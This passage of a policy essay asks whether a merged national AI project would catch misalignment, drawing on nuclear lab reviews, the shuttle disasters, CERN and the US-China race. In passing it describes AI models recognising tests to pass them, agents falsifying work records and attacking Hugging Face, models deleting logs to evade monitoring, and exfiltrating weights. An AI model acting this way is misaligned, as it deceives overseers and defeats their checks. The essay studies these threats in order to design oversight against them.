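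Until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, the laboratories could settle a disagreement with a nuclear test. Since then, they have relied much more on reviewing each other's calculations. They use different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves, so they have more reason to trust a prediction when both arrive at it. When they disagree, they look for the cause, and the National Academies report that this has resolved some long-standing differences about plutonium.

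Every year, separate Livermore teams assess four Los Alamos weapons and report directly to the Los Alamos director. The law also requires a "red team" to challenge the laboratory's own assessments (Shalles, 2020, *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*). The director has to summarise both groups' findings in a letter to the secretaries of energy and defense. The letter then goes to the president and Congress, so a director who disagrees with the reviewers can't easily keep their conclusions from the government.

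One of the clearest examples of a reviewer catching a fault comes from Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads. Its staff made a mathematical error in work on a safety signal for the system that arms and fires a weapon. Sandia's own reviewers missed the error, but a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who hadn't worked on weapons systems, found it. The Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem.

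This supports Landau, since a newcomer with a different background caught what several experienced people had missed. But the National Academies also heard of cases where reviewers found a problem and the Air Force or Navy didn't adopt the suggested fix, perhaps because of the cost.

The reviews have also become less independent in some ways. In 1996 and 1997, two separate teams re-examined the W76 warhead in depth. The laboratories later replaced these reviews with smaller, less formal ones that people found less cumbersome. Some observers worry that the laboratories are becoming more alike as staff move between them and share codes. Teams inside an AI project could become more alike in the same way.

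Rivalry between the laboratories has also caused trouble. According to Washington Monthly, Livermore's scientists wrongly concluded at the end of the Cold War that the Los Alamos design for the W88 warhead was unsafe, and advised against building it. In a later contest to design a replacement warhead, each laboratory had to criticise the other's design at a large meeting that included defence officials. Both designs improved, but the National Academies found that the way officials ran the contest left "deep resentments". The annual reviews cause less friction because no funding depends on them.

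However, an outsider can learn a lot from rivals who dislike each other. Washington Monthly quotes Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studies the weapons laboratories, as saying that when he wants to hear what is wrong with a big project at Los Alamos or Livermore, he goes to the other laboratory. A single AI project with two laboratories might preserve some of this benefit, provided that staff could talk to outsiders.

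### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s Livermore was developing a laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, to shoot down Soviet missiles. In December 1984 Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief American arms control negotiator, that one device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down every Soviet land-based missile. Roy Woodruff, who directed the laboratory's weapons work, drafted a reply calling this "very unlikely". *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), the General Accounting Office's report to Congress on the dispute, found that Livermore's director preferred Woodruff not to send that letter or an earlier one correcting Teller, and Woodruff sent neither.

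GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) found that Livermore's own scientists had questioned the accuracy of some measurements of the laser's power. The Los Angeles Times' *Congressmen's Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon* reported that members of Congress asked for a test to be delayed until the laboratory had corrected the problems, but the Pentagon refused. GAO later agreed that a delay was unnecessary and denied that the instruments had a "design flaw". According to the National Academies, Los Alamos eventually showed that the laser concept was infeasible.

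People inside Livermore were therefore quite good at noticing problems, and a second laboratory with the same owner helped confirm them. Disclosing them went worse. Woodruff briefed Nitze in person for about two hours but left nothing in writing. After Woodruff's complaint became public, Energy Secretary John Herrington said the matter should be "fought out inside the lab", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

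GAO found, however, that Livermore's official statements, including some of Woodruff's own, had been similar to most of the claims he objected to. In January 1984, for example, Woodruff told officials that two of three test measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The Livermore scientists GAO consulted disagreed about which of Teller's statements were accurate. When experts from the same laboratory disagree, a government may need advice from an outside expert.

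### Challenger and Columbia

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The officials who made the final decision didn't hear about the argument. A seal failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

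In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. The foam had made a hole in the wing, and Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth.

In both cases the engineers had noticed a possible danger in time to act. Managers in effect asked them to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe. The Columbia engineers needed pictures to prove their case but couldn't order them. Foam had also come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. An AI company might come to treat log deletion the same way if its models had deleted a few dozen files without anything worse happening.

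Sagan thinks the space shuttle's backup parts may have made it less safe. Each booster joint had two O-rings, but the cold at Challenger's launch affected both. He argues that confidence in the second ring encouraged managers to accept a risk they might otherwise have refused.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found overconfident managers and a weakened safety programme at NASA, where it had expected a much stronger safety organisation than the "silent safety" system that investigators criticised after Challenger. It called for an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, this authority alone would grant exceptions to technical standards, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready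 to launch. A board member quoted by the journalist Graham Warwick said that the shuttle programme "should not be deciding its own margins".

NASA set up an independent engineering authority, but the foam problem continued. BTW Media reports that a task group judged NASA to have met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations the board wanted it to carry out before flying again. The next shuttle, Discovery, flew in July 2005 and lost another large piece of foam. Before the following flight, in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching because more foam might come off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the flight went well. He did so partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

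This was an improvement, because the person making the decision now heard the objection and had to answer it. But the case also shows that officials outside the shuttle programme could object on the record and still be unable to stop a launch. The safe landing doesn't show that Griffin was right, because Challenger and Columbia had also flown safely many times before their accidents.

### Two detectors on one machine

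At CERN, two teams study the same proton collisions with different detectors, ATLAS and CMS. Each team has about 3,000 scientists, most of whom work for universities and institutes in many countries, and each analyses its own data. In July 2012 both announced the discovery of a new particle, later identified as the Higgs boson. ATLAS put its mass at 126.0 GeV and CMS put it at 125.3 GeV. Measurement error could explain the difference.

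The agreement was convincing because a fault in one detector was unlikely to produce the same false signal in the other. Both teams could still have made the same mistake, since they used the same accelerator and relied on much of the same theory. But CERN gave them enough independence to make their shared result far stronger than a single team's would have been.

In December 2015 both teams saw more pairs of photons than they expected at an energy of about 750 GeV, which might have meant another new particle. The excess was 3.6 standard deviations at ATLAS and 2.6 at CMS, and physicists usually want 5 before they claim a discovery. The figures fell to about 2.0 and 1.2 once the teams allowed for all the other energies at which an excess might have appeared by chance. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about the possible particle, but in August 2016, with about five times as much data, both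 teams reported that the excess had disappeared.

Two independent teams can therefore see the same false alarm. In this case neither team had made an obvious error, and the remedy was to collect more data before announcing a discovery. If an AI project runs thousands of tests on a model, some results will look alarming by chance, and a second team may occasionally see the same pattern. A rule that stopped the project for months after every such result would soon lose support, but the project could require more tests before releasing the model.

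In the third case, a team running a detector in Italy called OPERA reported in September 2011 that neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter, had travelled there from CERN faster than light, arriving about 60 nanoseconds early. The team repeated the measurement in November with shorter pulses of neutrinos and got almost the same result. Early in 2012 it found a loose fibre-optic cable that had distorted the timing. In March, the team running ICARUS, a separate detector in the same underground laboratory, reported that neutrinos from the same beam had arrived when expected.

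OPERA's second measurement was careful, but it was almost useless for finding the error because the team had used the same faulty cable. ICARUS could check the claim because its measurement didn't depend on that cable. Two AI teams that shared monitoring software would have the same problem. The OPERA team deserves credit for publishing a result it couldn't explain and asking others to examine it, which a secret project would find very hard to do.

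### What made the checks work

The better checks had more independence than NASA's engineers did:

| Who did the checking | Money | Careers | Data and methods | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos and Livermore | Separate budgets, though one agency funds both | Mostly separate | Different codes and physics models, some shared data | None directly, but the president and Congress receive their findings |
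| Engineers before the shuttle disasters | Depended on the shuttle programme or its contracts | Managers responsible for the launch could overrule them | Mostly the programme's own | None |
| ATLAS and CMS | Separate, from many countries | Mostly at separate universities and institutes | Different detectors, same accelerator | Each controls only its own publications |
| ICARUS, checking OPERA | Separate | Separate | A different detector, same neutrino beam | None |

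The evidence most strongly supports using separate methods. The British reviewer and the ICARUS team succeeded where people closer to the original work had failed or repeated the error. Separate funding and careers also matter because they make it easier to keep using a different method and to report an unwelcome result. CMS physicists don't need ATLAS's approval to keep their jobs, but Thiokol's engineers worked for a company that depended on NASA for its contract.

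The successful checkers had no veto, so the case for giving checkers a veto comes mainly from NASA's failures. Physicists can wait months for ICARUS to report because a wrong claim about neutrinos hurts nobody. Safety checks on a shuttle have to be finished before it launches, and a dangerous AI training run is more like a shuttle launch. The board in Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's project design, which would have to approve each stage of development, is therefore a better model for AI than CERN's arrangements.

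A government could apply these conditions without several AI companies. Suppose a project's main laboratory is in California and a second team, paid by the German government, works in Germany. The German scientists have university jobs to return to and write their own monitoring software. If they find that a model deletes log files, the California laboratory can't deploy it until somebody outside both teams has judged the evidence. The German scientists wouldn't get a bigger budget if the model failed, so the Californians would have less reason to dismiss them as rivals.

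This would cost much more than an ordinary internal review, and NASA's experience suggests that a government might cut the second team after a few years without an accident. Warwick reports that the shuttle's budget and workforce shrank by 40% in the 1990s. The weapons laboratories have kept two design teams for more than 70 years, but Congress supported their rivalry and wrote some of the reviews into law.

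### A bomb doesn't try to pass its test

All three comparisons have a serious weakness, because warheads, O-rings and neutrinos can't deceive the people who study them. A misaligned model might recognise a test and behave well until it ended. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also falsified records of their work.

Independent teams may therefore be less useful for AI than for physics. When ATLAS and CMS both see nothing, there is probably nothing large to see, but a deceptive model may pass two teams' tests because it recognised both. More data of the same kind won't help much either, though it settled the question about 750 GeV. The second team would need to examine something the model couldn't easily control, such as its internal activity or how its training had rewarded it.

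AI also changes much faster than the weapons in the American stockpile. Livermore's reviewers can spend a year on a warhead that has existed for decades, while an AI project might replace its model several times in a year. Both laboratories can also compare their calculations with data from more than 1,000 past nuclear explosions, but an AI project would have no record of past superintelligences to compare a new one with.

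Catching spies is in some ways a closer comparison, because a spy does try to pass the test. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed lie detector tests in 1986 and 1991. Investigators from the CIA and the FBI, longtime rivals, eventually worked together on the case. They found that he had made large bank deposits soon after meetings with a Soviet diplomat. Ames had been spying for nearly nine years when the FBI arrested him in 1994.

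## Racing between states, and secrecy, under one project

If the United States merged its AI companies into one project, that project could still be in a race with China, even if its internal checks were excellent. Its head might answer to a president who had promised to win. To protect its secrets from foreign spies, the project would also have to keep many of them from scientists who might find a fault.

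### Would a merger buy time against China?

In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson point out that speeding up American AI could make the race less dangerous. A country that is seven months ahead can spend at most seven months investigating a model that may be misaligned before its rival catches up. If combining the American companies' chips in one project stretched the lead to ten months, the project could investigate for up to ten.

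Several things might cancel this gain. Bureaucracy might slow the merged project down. China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently than the United States did. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it would have more reason to steal the project's best model.

A lead is worth less if the other side can steal the model behind it. In an invented example, separate American companies are seven months ahead, with a 20% chance that China steals their best model and wipes out the lead. Their expected lead is 5.6 months. A merged project that is ten months ahead has a larger expected lead as long as the chance of theft stays below 44%. But if China also merges its developers and gains back four months, the American project is only six months ahead, and the chance of theft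 has to stay below about 7% for merging to increase the expected lead. China's response could easily matter more than the extra chips.

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging American AI developers into one project would intensify the race with China. They might be wrong if China has too little computing power to respond. But Chinese developers have stayed fairly close behind with far fewer chips, so giving one American project even more chips might not lengthen the American lead by much.

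A longer lead also helps only if the project's leaders are willing to use it up by slowing down, which would be hard in a programme created to reach AGI first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for such a programme in 2024, but its proposal didn't require companies to merge. It recommended long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so Congress could have sped up the race with China while the companies kept racing each other.

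### A race both sides might prefer to avoid

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. People who want the United States to race tend to assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If they are right, China would see an American project close to success as a threat to its survival, and might attack it. Both governments would also be rushing to build something they might not be able to control. Even a successful project would give its leaders enough power to endanger democracy at home.

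Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by racing no matter what the other does.

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each government, and racing alone is worth only 3 because the winner may lose control of its AI. If both race, each gets 2, and a government that holds back while the other races gets 0. If the other government holds back with probability q, restraint is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is therefore better when a government is more than two-thirds confident that the other will hold back.

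If researchers caught a frontier model scheming, both governments might conclude that racing is more dangerous than they had thought. If the payoff from racing alone then fell to 2 and the payoff when both race fell to 1, restraint would be better whenever q is more than one third. Finding misalignment could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, but only if both governments see the evidence and believe it. A government that still values winning alone at more than 4 will race however much it trusts the other.

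The physicist Max Tegmark also objects to alliances racing to build AI. In 2024 Dario Amodei suggested that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by scaling quickly and restricting its adversaries' access to chips. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark calls the likely result a "suicide race". He thinks that, unlike in an ordinary arms race, everyone would lose, because somebody would build AGI before anybody knew how to control it. He also thinks the strategy virtually guarantees that China would race too. His criticism applies to any American-led project without China, including Will MacAskill's.

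Tegmark proposes that each country set safety standards out of self-interest. Companies could sell AI tools that people can control, but couldn't develop AGI until they gave numerical guarantees of its safety. His examples of such guarantees are failure rates below 0.0001% per hour for jet engines and meltdown risks below 0.0001% per year for nuclear reactors. The United States and China could later align their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

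Tests alone couldn't provide a guarantee like that for AGI. To be 95% sure that a model fails less than once in a million hours, its developer would need to test it for about three million hours without a failure, and even that would prove little if the model could tell when it was being tested. In practice, Tegmark's standard would ban AGI until researchers found a much better way to check a model's aims.

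One reader replied that the main disagreement is over whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who mostly fears a Chinese victory could accept much of what Tegmark says and still want to race. Amodei has moved somewhat closer to Tegmark's position, since the last step of his pacing plan would include authoritarian governments.

### RAND keeps its options open

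The research institute RAND recommends that the United States not commit to a strategy for superintelligence yet, an approach it calls "Freedom of Action". Its paper, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), also compares seven more definite strategies that the country might need later. Under one, the United States would lead AI development and suppress everyone else's. Under another, it would lead a consortium that included China, with pooled computing power, shared governance and monitoring. Under a third, it would halt its own frontier work and use every available means to stop foreign programmes, including destroying them.

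The best choice depends on things nobody knows, such as how close the danger is, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, and whether governments can restrain themselves or each other. RAND would therefore spend money now on preparations that could help under several strategies, including better ways to see what frontier systems at home and abroad can do, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans.

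The first two would help catch misalignment under any arrangement. A merger fits the approach less well because a government that had put the companies' staff, chips and records into one organisation would struggle to recreate independent rivals. But waiting can also close off options. If models are already close to being dangerous, a government that spends two years preparing to choose may end up in a race by default.

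Clark thinks the current American approach mostly resembles another of RAND's seven strategies, acceleration, which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

### What classification would do

A national project would probably classify much of its work. Secrecy can hide a danger from the people closest to it, as it did in the Manhattan Project. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his memoir, *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant didn't know what they were making. Their superiors knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and thought the plant would never hold enough to be dangerous. They didn't know that far less uranium can start a chain reaction when it is dissolved in water. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the problem, and Feynman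 went to Oak Ridge to explain it. The army had to relax its secrecy before the plant could protect its workers.

Dividing an AI project's staff into compartments could cause similar trouble. Fewer outsiders could also notice problems, because customers wouldn't use the classified models and public testers such as Gray Swan couldn't run them.

Confirming a fault would be slower too. Outside evaluators would need security clearances, which can take months and may rule out many foreign researchers. An official could choose evaluators who rarely raised objections, and no independent laboratory could repeat their tests.

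Secrecy under a single project would harm disclosure most. Companies already keep a lot secret, as METR found at Anthropic. But an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement usually risks a lawsuit, while one who gives classified information to a newspaper risks prison. American law does protect staff who take classified concerns to an inspector general or to Congress through approved channels. But managers can still punish them by taking away their clearances, and with them their jobs. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals couldn't review the reasons for denying a clearance. Later rules forbid officials from using clearance decisions to retaliate, but appeals stay mostly within the executive branch.

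Secrecy has a more mixed effect on whether officials act on a fault. Officials who learn of one in private may find it easier to stop a training run because they can do so without public embarrassment, but if they do nothing, the public can't press them to act. A secret pause also can't reassure China.

A classified discovery also wouldn't warn anyone abroad who was making the same mistake. Anthropic found break-ins by its own models after OpenAI's public admission prompted it to look. If an American project hid a similar incident, Chinese developers might not know to look.

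### Stolen models

The best reason for secrecy is that somebody might steal the model weights. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 3.2 terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Thieves with enough chips could then run it without the developer's monitors and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Theft of a model matters even if the developer has caught the model's fault. The project could withdraw a model after confirming that it deleted logs to avoid monitoring, but it couldn't withdraw the stolen copy. The thieves might know nothing about the fault and might use the model for hacking or for training its successor. They would have little reason to use computing power to monitor it. Strong security against theft would also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy its own weights to an outside computer.

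Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to protect better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal. Similarly, the Manhattan Project's secrecy didn't stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, from giving the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

The government could also protect several companies at once. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that it could provide strong security itself or require companies to meet a high standard, which the companies might do willingly because so much money is at stake.

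Stealing one of the best closed models currently gains a thief less than it otherwise would, because anyone can download a model only a few months behind and run it without any checks. If a single project banned frontier training elsewhere, that gap would grow, and a stolen copy of the project's model would be more valuable and more dangerous.

A project can protect its weights without hiding its failures. It could keep the weights and the details of its training methods secret while publishing how often its models cheat, what its inspectors disagreed about and which incidents it had reported. Some findings would reveal too much about the training to publish, and inspectors with security clearances would have to judge those in private. But if officials can classify anything that embarrasses the project, they could use security as an excuse to avoid proper scrutiny.

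### What governments will accept

Governments have spent the autumn of 2026 discussing rules and warnings while leaving AI development to companies. On 21 September, leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. This institution might become a useful watchdog, but the call doesn't propose giving it the power to stop a training run. The United States, China and Britain were not among the original signatories.

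The American position is the largest obstacle. In February Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" (EconoTimes, *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency*, 2026). At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules, while China's president, Xi Jinping, urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The European Union's technology chief has promised to keep seeking an agreement. But Trump has called the existential risk from AI a "hoax" (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). If he believes that, he will see much less reason to hold back, even if he trusts China to do the same.

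Trump has agreed to something narrower with China. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that he and Xi agreed at their September summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), each government covers the channel in one sentence and doesn't define an incident. Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

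The hotline could help with disclosure after a serious incident, and shared testing methods could help each country notice faults in its own models, but neither lets one country confirm what the other says. A government might also keep quiet about a fault that made its project look weak, especially while the two countries are still arguing over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

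Britain has the most ambitious plan that might include both countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out the compact's four guardrails. Three closely match the steps in catching misalignment: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The fourth is broader and covers using AI for good and keeping it from criminals.

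Burnham's government is putting this agreement ahead of a British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That is a gamble, because Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs both the United States and China. The G20's leaders won't meet under Britain's presidency until late November 2027, and their agreements aren't legally binding. By then, Anthropic will probably have finished the model it plans to start pre-training in January.

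A single project that included both the United States and China therefore looks out of reach for now, because each would have to give the other access to technology it is still trying to keep for itself. A coalition under American leadership would be easier to arrange, and four of the nine founding members MacAskill proposes (Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands) signed the September call. Trump might also object less to a project in which the United States held most of the votes. But Tegmark warned about this kind of alliance, and it would still have to race China.
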